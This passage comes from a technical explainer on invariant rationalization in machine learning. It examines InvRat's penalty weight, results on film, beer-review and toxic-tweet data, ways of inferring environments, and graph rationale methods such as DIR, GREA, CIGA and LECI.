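| X3 (palate) | 0.4686 | 0.4682 | 0.0004 | 0.98 |

MMI, which corresponds to λ = 0, selects the summary over the smell sentence because the summary's loss is 0.0017 bits lower. The summary's penalty is λ times a gap that is also about 0.0017 bits, so the smell sentence has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 0.99. At λ = 1 the two objectives differ by 0.00002 bits, and at λ = 10 the objective is 0.484 for the summary and 0.469 for the smell sentence. No value of λ rules out selecting the smell sentence and the summary together, because that pair has no gap.

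These figures assume exact probabilities, and a real sample adds noise. In 10,000 reviews, the size of Chang and colleagues' beer training set, the smell sentence and the summary would indicate different scores about 1,800 times. Each would be correct in roughly half of those cases. Chance variation in that split moves the difference between the two losses by about 0.013 bits, eight times the gap. MMI would select the smell sentence about 45% of the time. This rises to about 84% with λ = 10 and more than 99% with λ = 100, if both predictors match the observed frequencies exactly.

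A larger λ helps here because the gap is much less noisy than the difference between the losses. Even so, a standard test that uses both favorable and unfavorable summaries would need about 4,100 reviews to detect the gap 80% of the time.

More environments can make the noise worse. A predictor that is given the brand can fit accidental differences between brands, so even a perfectly invariant sentence shows a gap in the training data. With two brands and 10,000 reviews, this false gap averages 0.00014 bits. If the same reviews came from 100 brands, it would average 0.014 bits.

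### Why not choose a very large λ?

Lin and colleagues prove both a lower and an upper limit for λ in a related setting, where a fixed mask selects features for all examples:

(H(Y) + δC/2) / (δC − 4ε) − 1/2 ≤ λ ≤ γ / (4ε) − 1/2.

C is the smallest gap that any single spurious feature produces, and δ is the fraction of that gap that must remain when other features join it. Every feature must lower the uncertainty about the label by at least γ, and ε is the predictors' error, the amount by which their losses may exceed the true entropies. Within these limits, minimizing the objective selects exactly the direct causes. λ has an upper limit because it multiplies the predictors' errors along with the gap, and if it is large enough, the errors can outweigh the benefit of a useful feature.

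The lower limit on λ is far higher than the example needs because the formula allows for spurious features that predict the label perfectly. With one sentence per rationale and perfect predictors, C is 0.0004 bits and the limit is about 2,300. The theorem also assumes that δ is positive. Lin and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, but it fails in Chang and colleagues' example once two sentences are allowed, because adding the smell sentence to the summary removes the gap.

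A λ that large is risky if the causal relation is only approximately stable. Suppose the smell sentence agrees with the score 93% of the time for the second brand, instead of 90%. Its gap is then 0.0021 bits, compared with 0.0019 for the summary. The smell sentence still predicts much better, but the selector switches to the summary once λ exceeds about 370. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that enforcing independence from the environment can discard information that helps predict the label. It finds that modeling the environment's effect can work better than removing it.

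Researchers choose λ on validation data, and the choice depends on where those data come from. If they have the same mix of brands as the training data, the summary predicts slightly better and the best choice appears to be λ = 0. Chang and colleagues avoided this by validating on reviews in which the spurious relation was weaker or absent, which gave the method some information about the shift it would face. Chuang and colleagues did not search over λ. From the training checkpoints with close to the best overall performance, they chose the one with the fewest false alarms on tweets with the attributes that had biased earlier models.

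In related methods, the same penalty weight can be too strong for a network to learn well from a random start and too weak to keep it at a good solution. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested nine methods for out-of-distribution data on the colored digits, each with five penalty weights. Starting from random networks, all nine failed at every weight. Ordinary training beforehand helped, but too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The paper then started six of the methods from a network that already used only the digit's shape, with the largest weight tried earlier. Performance still fell as training drew the networks back toward color. InvRat was not among the nine, and its penalty comes from a trained predictor, so the results may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that training can fail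 to reach the intended solution even when the objective is sound.

### When the aware predictor is undertrained

InvRat measures the gap with networks that are still being trained. If the aware predictor ignores the environment, its loss on the summary is 0.4673 bits, the same as the agnostic predictor's, so the measured gap is zero even though the summary is not invariant. A small error is enough to cause this, since probabilities that are off by about one and a half percentage points raise a predictor's loss by roughly 0.0017 bits.

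If the aware predictor's loss is higher than the agnostic predictor's, ReLU sets the penalty and its gradient to zero, and the selector goes back to plain MMI. With h(t) = t the gradient remains, but it may push the selector toward rationales that the aware predictor has not yet learned to use. An undertrained agnostic predictor creates an apparent gap for a rationale that has none. Overfitting can also close the gap, because predictors that have memorized the training reviews have almost no loss with or without the environment as input.

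The aware predictor must adapt to a selector that changes the rationales every round. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a system where one network learns to tell expert reasoning from a language model's. With only one update per round, that network lags behind and its signal becomes noisy. Remedies include updating it several times per round and training it on stored examples from earlier rounds. The equivalent in InvRat is to update the aware predictor several times for each selector update.

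A small gap during training is therefore weak evidence of invariance. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) describes a text encoder trained so that an opposing classifier could not recover a protected attribute, such as the writer's race. In one case the opposing classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but a new classifier with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a model that got stuck in a state where its own opponent failed but one trained afterwards succeeded easily. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that attributes could still be recovered after such training, and gives the opponent's limited capacity as one cause.

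These systems try to hide an attribute completely, whereas InvRat requires only that knowing the environment not improve the prediction of the label. The same check still applies to InvRat, though. After training, one can freeze the selector, train two new predictors on its rationales until they stop improving, and measure the gap between them on reviews that neither has seen.

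## What did the experiments on text find?

Chang and colleagues tested InvRat on two collections of reviews with known spurious features. They planted the feature in the film reviews themselves, and for the beer reviews they used the correlations between aspect scores that Lei and colleagues had deliberately reduced. InvRat selected better rationales than ordinary MMI training in both tests. Later researchers reproduced part of this advantage, but in 2024 a new run of the MMI baseline scored higher than the InvRat results that other papers had cited.

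### Planted punctuation in film reviews

The film data are 50,000 reviews from IMDB, half for training and half for validation and testing. The label is whether the reviewer's score was positive. Chang and colleagues divided the training reviews at random into two environments and put a comma or a period at the start of each sentence. Their printed formula gives a comma the same probability in positive and negative reviews, so the marks would be unrelated to the label. This looks like a misprint, because they describe the marks as strongly correlated with the label. They evidently meant that a review gets a comma with probability α if it is positive and 1 − α if it is negative, and otherwise gets a period.

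α was 0.9 and 0.7 in the two training environments. It was 0.5 in the validation data, which makes the marks useless, and 0.1 and 0.3 in the test data, which reverses their meaning. A model that read only a single mark would be right about 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

The MMI baseline classified 72.25% of the test reviews correctly and selected planted punctuation in 78.24% of them. InvRat classified 87.05% correctly and never selected a planted mark. The baseline must also have used other words, since its accuracy would have been far below 50% with the marks alone. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player method from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, whose third network predicts the label from the unselected words. The selector would have to include every mark to keep that network from succeeding.

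This is an easy case for the invariance condition. As with the colored digits, the environments change how the planted feature depends on the label, so adding a mark to a good rationale makes it violate the condition. The violation is also large. For a rationale of one mark, knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.722 to 0.675 bits, and this gap of 0.047 bits is more than 25 times the gap for the closing summary of the gueuze review. The result confirms that the training procedure can remove a feature that badly violates the condition, but natural spurious features may violate it much less.

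### Correlated scores in beer reviews

Chang and colleagues built the environments from the aspect scores, although they had earlier suggested using beer brands. For each target aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its score from the scores for the other aspects, leaving out the overall score. A small prediction error meant that the scores in a review were closely correlated. The first training environment came from the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors, and the second came from the next quarter. They took the validation data and the reviews for a human test from the remaining half, where the scores were least correlated. Each training environment had 5,000 reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

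This procedure breaks a rule of invariant causal prediction, because the regression error depends on the target score. If a reviewer loves a beer's smell but hates its palate, the error is large, so the smell score affects whether the review enters the training data. With these environments, even the smell sentence might fail the invariance condition. The method can still work in practice, but its theory does not cover this experiment.

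All three methods selected one unbroken block of 10, 20 or 30 words. Chang and colleagues compared the blocks with the sentences that annotators had marked for each aspect. Precision is the share of selected words that are in the marked sentences, recall is the share of words in the marked sentences that the method selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Aspect | Words | F1, MMI | F1, three-player | F1, InvRat | Accuracy, MMI (%) | Accuracy, three-player (%) | Accuracy, InvRat (%) |
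|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 | 75.20 | 77.55 | 75.65 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 | 77.70 | 82.56 | 81.30 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 | 81.65 | 80.55 | 82.85 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 | 75.30 | 80.75 | 77.95 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 | 78.85 | 82.95 | 81.90 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 | 83.10 | 84.40 | 84.40 |
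| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 | 75.00 | 76.60 | 76.10 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 | 77.10 | 79.75 | 80.45 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 | 78.55 | 81.85 | 81.00 |

InvRat had the highest F1 in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was aroma with 10 words, where the three-player method led by 0.21 points. InvRat's lead was largest for appearance and fairly small for palate with 10 words. The short blocks score low partly because of their length. Judging from the precision and recall figures, the marked passages on appearance are about 23 words long, so even a perfect block of 10 words would have an F1 of only about 60.

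The methods had similar accuracy. The three-player method was the most accurate in six comparisons and tied with InvRat in another. For appearance with 20 words, it predicted 82.56% of the labels correctly, although only 15.63% of its selected words were in sentences about appearance. InvRat predicted 81.30% correctly, with 58.03% of its words in those sentences. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model with the worse rationales. The wrong words may have predicted the labels well because the scores for different aspects were still strongly correlated in the validation reviews, or because the selector encoded the label in its choice of block, which would make the rationales degenerate.

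In the human test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw only the selected words and guessed which aspect they described. The test used 400 reviews per aspect, and workers guessed correctly most often from InvRat's selections for every aspect and length. Both this test and F1 measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### A hint from the validation data

In the film reviews, Chang and colleagues tuned λ on validation data where the punctuation marks were useless for prediction, so the most accurate settings tended to be those that made the model ignore them. The validation data, as well as the invariance penalty, therefore provided information about which feature would fail in the test.

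The MMI baseline had the same validation data but no setting like λ to control how strongly it avoids unstable features. Someone who had labeled reviews without the spurious relation could also add them to the training data, but Chang and colleagues did not compare InvRat with an MMI model trained that way. Another problem is that the beer accuracies in the table are the best reached on the validation data, with no separate test set to confirm them.

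Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, ran a similar punctuation test without this hint. They put one mark at the start of each beer review and made it agree with the label 80% of the time in both the training and the validation data. The test reviews had no added marks. On the validation data, InvRat selected 40.3% of the marks when predicting aroma and 7.2% when predicting palate, while the MMI baseline selected 97.4% and 55.7%. InvRat still avoided many of the marks, but no longer all of them.

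It is unclear how much of this was due to the invariance condition. The only environments Zhang and colleagues describe came from estimated aspect scores. If they used these here too, the mark was equally reliable in both environments, so the penalty did little to keep the selector from choosing it. Folded rationalization selected nearly as few of the marks as InvRat (41.2% and 11.6%), and it uses no environments. In that method, the selector and predictor share part of their network.

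### False alarms in toxic-language detection

Chuang and colleagues tested whether InvRat could reduce known biases in a classifier that detects toxic tweets. Their data contained about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. Classifiers trained on such data often flag harmless tweets as toxic because the tweets mention a minority or use African American English.

The researchers used a word list to find tweets with neutral identity terms (such as "gay" or "Muslim"), offensive identity terms, or other swear words. A topic model assigned each tweet to one of four dialect groups. They trained one version of InvRat with the word categories as environments and another with the dialect groups. They measured bias by the false positive rate, the percentage of non-toxic tweets in a category that the model flags as toxic. F1 here measures how well the model detects toxic tweets, not how well its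 rationales match human markings.

| Model | Overall F1 | False positives, neutral identity terms (%) | Offensive identity terms (%) | Swear words (%) | African American English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, word environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

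InvRat's clearest improvement was on neutral identity terms, where both versions cut the false positive rate by more than half. Deleting the listed words more than doubled that rate. But F1 in the same category fell from 90.1 to 85.5 with word environments and to 85.9 with dialect environments. Since false positives also fell, the models must have missed more toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the small number of tweets in the category and problems with the labels may explain the drop in F1.

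The result for offensive identity terms is based on very few tweets. Every rate reported in that column is consistent with an average over three runs on 14 non-toxic tweets. If there were 14, the fall from 81.0% to 71.4% is a difference of between one and two tweets per run on average.

Chuang and colleagues also list results from earlier work for methods that used a larger version of the same language model. One method, which trained the classifier together with a second model that captured only the bias, reduced the false positive rate for swear words to 43.7%, but its overall F1 was only 85.6. Another trained on a hard third of the tweets and had an overall F1 of 92.6, with false positive rates of 6.3% for neutral identity terms and 13.7% for African American English. InvRat did better than this second method on identity terms and swear words, but slightly worse on African American English.

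The dialect environments worked at least as well as the word environments in every word category, even though the word environments targeted those categories directly. The invariance condition may explain this, because it can favor keeping the words that the researchers wanted to exclude. If the rationale includes an identity term, the term already identifies the tweet's environment, so the environment-aware predictor has no advantage and the penalty is zero. If the selector drops the term, the environment-aware predictor may gain an advantage, which would raise the penalty.

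Part of the improvement may also come from picking the training checkpoint with the fewest false alarms on validation data. Chuang and colleagues describe this rule only for InvRat, and it might have improved the ordinary classifier too.

Chuang and colleagues' examples are mixed. In some tweets that the ordinary classifier had wrongly flagged, the selector left out words such as "bullshit" and the prediction became correct. In others, it dropped offensive words from tweets that the annotators had labeled toxic, and the model classified them as non-toxic. When a tweet was obviously harmless, the selector tended to choose no words and the predictor then classified it as non-toxic, so even a correct prediction came with no explanation.

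### Later runs on the beer reviews

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, reran InvRat as a baseline for their method, which selects several passages per review. They sampled 60,000 beer reviews without favoring high or low correlations and chose the settings by accuracy on validation reviews from the same sample, so InvRat was tuned without information about a coming shift. With blocks of 20 words, InvRat's average F1 over five aspects was 34.8, compared with 24.9 for MMI and 25.0 for the three-player method. With 10 words, InvRat averaged 25.5 and MMI 23.2, but MMI did better on aroma and palate.

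Antognini and Faltings tested InvRat on Amazon electronics reviews with blocks of 30 words. Its F1 was 32.4, better than the MMI baseline's 23.8 but below the three-player method's 36.0. Its accuracy was 71.5%, lower than the MMI baseline's 75.5%. In a human test on the beer reviews, participants had to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive, and InvRat came second to Antognini and Faltings's own method. They do not explain how they divided the reviews into environments.

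Zhang and colleagues ran InvRat with BERT, a larger pretrained language model, on a cleaned public subset of the beer reviews. With rationales of about 10% of the text and a penalty for scattered words, InvRat's F1 for appearance was 11.5 points above the MMI baseline's. Its leads of 1.2 points for aroma and 2.2 for palate were no larger than the variation between runs.

They also estimated how much removing a single selected word lowers the predicted probability of the label. This is closer to a measure of faithfulness than overlap with human markings, because it tests the predictor's response. But they used it as a sign of causal rationales, and their own method, which had the largest drops, trains the selector to increase them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, argue that researchers can concentrate on plausibility because the predictor never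 sees the unselected words. Jacovi and Goldberg had already disputed that hiding those words is enough for faithfulness.

Several papers report InvRat results taken from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues took their figures for both InvRat and the MMI baseline from *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In those figures, InvRat has the higher F1 in seven of nine comparisons. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the same InvRat figures but reports a new run of the MMI baseline, which has the higher F1 in all nine. The table lists the MMI baseline's F1 first and InvRat's second.

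| Source of the figures | Rationale length | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 20 words | 12.3 / 53.5 | 34.3 / 42.6 | 21.6 / 48.0 |
| Antognini and Faltings | 20 words | 26.5 / 49.6 | 21.5 / 26.9 | 20.4 / 24.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of text | 25.2 / 36.7 | 32.0 / 33.2 | 29.7 / 31.9 |
| Yue and colleagues | 20% of text | 42.0 / 62.8 | 43.5 / 37.5 | 27.8 / 33.5 |
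| *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (InvRat figures copied) | 20% of text | 73.5 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 37.5 | 47.0 / 33.5 |

Training data, networks and rationale lengths differ between the rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much. InvRat leads for appearance in every study that reports both methods from the same source, but its lead for aroma and palate is much less certain.

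The last row compares a new run of one method with old figures for the other, so it does not show that MMI is better. Still, the baseline's F1 for appearance rose by 31.5 points between the last two rows, which is more than InvRat's 20.8-point lead in the earlier figures, so some of InvRat's apparent advantage may have come from poorly trained baselines. Small changes in training can have large effects in this field. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate of folded rationalization, its F1 for aroma rose from 28.0 to 35.4. However, Chang and colleagues trained on the most correlated half of the reviews, where MMI should have the most trouble, and the 2024 run did not repeat that test.

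The need for environments also made InvRat harder to reuse. The public beer data that Zhang and colleagues used give only one aspect score per review, so they trained models to estimate the missing scores before forming environments. They could not do the same with the hotel reviews, so they left InvRat out of that test. The 2024 paper also omits InvRat from its hotel-review test, partly because dividing the data for it requires special techniques. Yue and colleagues designed their method to work without environments because these are hard to observe and obtain.

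## What if the data carry no environment labels?

Most datasets do not record the environments that InvRat needs. Some researchers infer environment labels from the training data. Others, who mainly work with graphs such as molecules, create new environments by recombining parts of the training examples.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the spurious features that ordinary training picks up to find environments:

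1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, and give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates the invariance condition as badly as possible.
3. Freeze the division, and train a new model from scratch with a method that needs environments, such as invariant risk minimization.

To measure the violation in step 2, they multiply the reference model's output by a number w and compute the rate at which the loss in each environment changes with w at w = 1. If the model is the best one for an environment, no small change in w can lower the loss there, so the rate is zero. A large rate means the model is too confident or not confident enough in that environment.

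If the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, the division with the largest violation puts the examples in which the feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. These two environments can contrast more strongly than the real ones. On the colored digits, the new model classified 68.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 65.5% for invariant risk minimization with the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training.

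The method also helped on photographs of land birds and water birds, most of which had a matching background. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, and reached 84.6% when the training method was given the true groups. On online comments, worst-group accuracy in detecting toxicity rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, Creager and colleagues chose the settings for the comment experiment by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

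The method depends on the reference model relying on a spurious feature. In another experiment, Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in the colored digits. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape predicted the label better than color, so the reference model used shape. The inferred environments then differed in how well shape predicted the label, and the final model learned to ignore shape, the feature it should have used.

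The gueuze example shows the same dependence, using only the probabilities of the first environment. If the reference model uses only the closing summary, the 90% of reviews in which the summary agrees with the score become one environment, and the other 10% become the second. Knowing the environment now removes all the uncertainty that the summary leaves, a gap of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.0017 bits for the two brands. The smell sentence still agrees with the score in 90% of reviews in both environments, so it satisfies the condition exactly. The smell sentence and the summary together, which passed with the two brands, now fail with a gap of 0.26 bits.

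If the reference model uses only the smell sentence instead, the summary passes and the smell sentence fails, so invariant training selects the summary. Ordinary training doesn't favor either reference model, because swapping the smell sentence and the summary leaves every probability in the first environment unchanged.

### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In their example, the label agrees with one feature 75% of the time and with another 85% of the time, and the two disagreements are independent. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, produce exactly these data:

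- The first feature determines the label, with 25% errors. The second is an effect of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- The second feature determines the label, with 15% errors. The first is an effect of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

With environment labels, the two cases are easy to distinguish, because in each case only one feature has a stable relation to the label. Without them, the pooled data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer. The first case describes the colored digits, where shape is the cause. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset in which color is the cause, and measured accuracy after the spurious relation had reversed.

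| Training method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is the cause (%) | Test accuracy when color is the cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference succeeds in the first case because it treats whatever an ordinarily trained model relies on most as spurious. Such a model relies most on color in both cases, so the same assumption makes the method fail in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that, for pooled data of this kind, another process with different invariant features could always have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels.

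Assigning examples to environments individually can also make the division depend on the label. In the extreme case, all positive examples go into one environment and all negative ones into the other. The environment then determines the label, so every rationale Z has a gap of H(Y|Z), even if it contains the true cause. With h(t) = t, InvRat's objective becomes (1 + λ)H(Y|Z), which ranks rationales in the same order as MMI.

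Lin and colleagues therefore infer the division from side information, such as when or where each example was collected. Using only this information, a network learns the division that maximizes the invariance penalty. The method can identify the invariant features under two conditions. Those features must remain invariant under every division the side information allows, and each spurious feature must vary under at least one. As in invariant causal prediction, the side information therefore cannot be a direct cause or an effect of the label.

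On house prices, splitting by construction year gave a test error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.96 for environment inference. On satellite data, splitting by location raised accuracy in a new region from 58.3% to 66.1%. Splitting by climate raised it to only 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues say is because climate itself helps predict land cover.

The amount of side information also matters. In one test, the method predicted whether a face was smiling from photographs in which smiling correlated with gender, using other attributes such as age and eyeglasses as side information. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% when it was given the gender. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues need no separate side information,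 because they learn the division into environments from attributes that are independent of the label. Their proof also requires the data to meet certain conditions.

### Creating environments by intervention

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, assume that one part of each graph determines its label and that the rest can be exchanged. Their method, Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), treats each exchange as an intervention, which in causal inference means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. One round of training goes as follows:

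1. A graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from the node and its neighbors, serves as the selector. It scores every edge and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges as the rationale. The other edges form the complement.
2. The method pairs each rationale with complements from other graphs. Each pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied the rationale.
3. One classifier scores the possible labels from the rationale, and another scores them from the complement. The joint score is ŷ = ŷ_Z ⊙ σ(ŷ_S), where ŷ_Z and ŷ_S are the two sets of scores and σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1.
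4. For each complement s, the method averages the loss of the joint prediction over the rationales paired with s. This average is the risk R(s).
5. Training adjusts the selector, the encoder that represents the subgraphs, and the rationale classifier to minimize the mean and variance of these risks:

L_DIR = mean over s of R(s) + λ × variance over s of R(s).

The complement classifier learns to predict the label of the graph the complement came from, using a separate loss that does not affect the other networks. For a new graph, the model uses only the rationale and its classifier.

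The test graphs in Wu and colleagues' main experiment consist of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label. Suppose a batch contains a house on a tree, a cycle on a ladder and a crane on a wheel. If the selector picks the motifs, the complements are the three bases. The method pairs every motif with every base, so the tree accompanies each label equally often. If the average losses with the tree, ladder and wheel are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their mean is 0.3 and their variance is about 0.047. A model with a loss of 0.3 for all three bases has the same mean but no variance, so it scores better on the objective.

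The two subgraphs in a pair never form one graph. The new complement affects the loss only through the factor σ(ŷ_S), which changes how much the model learns from each pair. If most houses in the training data stand on trees, the complement classifier predicts "house" from a tree. The loss is then small for a house paired with a tree and larger for one paired with a wheel, so training concentrates on pairs in which the base is misleading.

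### Results on the motif graphs

In a share b of the training graphs, each motif appeared with its own assigned base. The test graphs combined motifs and bases at random and were larger, with an average of 89 nodes instead of 25. SAG Pool, one of the rival methods in the table, keeps the nodes that receive the most attention. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | No favored base | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
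|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| SAG Pool | 45.23 | 43.82 | 40.45 | 33.60 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

DIR was the most accurate method at every level, but at b = 0.9 it was only 6.5 points better than guessing. Its rationales were also mostly wrong. Only 19.2% of its five top-ranked edges were in the true motif at b = 0.9, and 25.7% when there was no favored base. The best other method scored 14.8% and 21.5%.

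DIR beat ordinary training by 4 points even when there was no spurious correlation to remove, so part of its advantage comes from something else. At b = 0.9 the advantage was 6.3 points, and the swaps without the variance term account for 3.5 of them. Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for these graphs, so the variance in the small example above would add only 0.0005 to the objective.

The comparison with invariant risk minimization is weak because Wu and colleagues gave that method random environments. Random subsets of the data differ only by chance, so they contain no information about which relation is unstable. All the methods also benefited from a hint like the one in the film reviews, because Wu and colleagues used validation graphs without the spurious relation to decide when to stop training.

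The theory behind DIR assumes that exactly one subgraph determines the label and that it can be separated from the rest of the graph. Wu and colleagues describe a case where this separation is impossible because each graph contains several houses and the spurious feature is whether they form a line or a ring. Cutting the ring into pieces destroys the spurious pattern but also loses some of the houses.

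When several subgraphs could serve as the rationale, Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest. Finding it takes too long in practice, so they fix the share of edges that the rationale contains. For the motif graphs, the share was 25%, or about 33 edges in an average test graph. A house motif has only six edges, so most of the rationale has to come from the base. For molecules, the share was 80%, so the explanation includes most of the molecule.

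### When the first split is wrong

DIR creates its environments from the selector's output, so an error in the selection also corrupts the environments. In the batch of three graphs, suppose the selector picks the bases as rationales, leaving the motifs as complements. When the method pairs the tree with a cycle, it keeps the label "house" because the tree came from a graph with a house. The predictor therefore learns to infer "house" from a tree, regardless of the motif.

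The variance term may not reveal the mistake. When a motif is used as the complement, it favors the correct label for one of the three graphs and a wrong label for the other two. If the networks treat the three labels alike, every complement gives the same average loss, so the variance is zero.

On the motif graphs, the mean loss can still correct the selection, because the motif always predicts the label and the base does so only with probability b. This would not work in the first environment of the gueuze example, where the smell sentence and the summary predict the score equally well. Wu and colleagues found that DIR's rationales changed mostly early in training and very little afterwards, so an early mistake may persist. The objective also does not rule out degenerate rationales.

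### Swapping complements as data augmentation

*Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses swaps mainly to create more training examples. Its method, GREA, gives each node a weight between 0 and 1, then computes one vector for the rationale and one for the complement. Adding the rationale vector of graph i to the complement vector of graph j creates an artificial example with the label of graph i. The predictor must predict this label from the artificial examples and from the rationale alone. GREA has no variance term, so it encourages invariance only by requiring the same prediction with every complement.

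On a dataset of 595 polymers, where the task was to predict how easily oxygen passes through the material, GREA explained 94% of the variation in the test data, compared with 46% without the swaps. DIR explained 14%, which rose to 92% when GREA's swaps were added. The polymers were split at random, so the result shows that swaps help with small datasets but doesn't show whether they help with OOD data. For molecules, Liu and colleagues separated the training and test data by chemical structure. GREA had the highest score on all seven molecule datasets, but some leads were small. On the HIV dataset, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus, its AUC was 79.3, compared with 78.2 for invariant risk minimization and 75.3 for DIR. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and random ranking scores 50.

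GREA assumes that any part of a graph outside the rationale can be replaced without changing the label. If the selector leaves part of the cause out of the rationale, these replacements train the predictor to ignore that part. Training the predictor to predict from the rationale alone discourages this error, but only if the missing part is needed for an accurate prediction.

GREA also computes its node vectors from the whole graph before it separates the rationale, so the rationale vector can contain information about the complement. This matters for invariance as well as for explanation. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the invariant subgraph does not make a model invariant if the complement can influence the prediction.

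Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, argue that combining vectors produces too little variety in the environments. They instead mix the complements of different graphs into new subgraphs and attach rationales to these subgraphs. They report that this improves on earlier methods by an average of 7.65% in finding rationales and 6.11% in classification.

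### Comparing rationales with the same label

*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CIGA, a method that does not create environments. CIGA assumes that graphs with the same label have similar causes even if they come from different environments. It therefore trains the selector to pick similar rationales for graphs with the same label and dissimilar rationales for graphs with different labels. With this rule alone, the selector could keep the whole graph, so the first version of CIGA must be given the size of the true rationale. The second version also rewards a complement that predicts the label, as long as it predicts no better than the rationale. If most houses stand on trees, moving the tree out of the rationale improves the objective because it makes the complement more predictive.

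CIGA replaces environment labels with the assumption that, among examples with the same label, the causal part varies no more than the spurious part. This is true of the motif graphs, where every house has the same shape but the base can differ. It would be false for the film reviews with planted punctuation, because reviewers express approval in many ways but most positive reviews have the same punctuation mark. A rule that favors similar rationales would therefore favor the mark.

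### Using environment labels after all

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that environment labels for graphs are often easy to get. Molecules, for example, can be grouped by size or core structure. Their method, LECI, adds two adversarial models to the selector and predictor. One is trained to predict the environment from the rationale, the other is trained to predict the label from the complement, and the selector is trained to make both fail. The first is meant to keep spurious parts out of the rationale, and the second to keep causal parts out of the complement.

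LECI needs both opponents. On motif graphs with new bases, accuracy was 58.4% with neither, 62.1% with only the label opponent, 64.0% with only the environment opponent and 84.6% with both. On graphs larger than those in training, the model did worse with either opponent alone than with neither.

Hiding the environment completely is a stricter requirement than the invariance condition. In the gueuze example, the smell sentence satisfies the invariance condition, but it is favorable more often for one brand than for the other, so LECI's first opponent would penalize it. LECI therefore assumes that the environment does not affect how often each cause occurs. LECI's second condition also fails if the complement depends on the label. In that case, Gui and colleagues prioritize the first condition and make the complement only as uninformative about the label as the first condition allows.

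### Accuracy on new graphs

The table compares the methods on graphs from distributions that differ from the training data. The motif rows give accuracy in percent, and the molecule rows give AUC. DrugOOD is a benchmark for drug discovery, and its assay split evaluates models on molecules from laboratory tests that were not in the training data.

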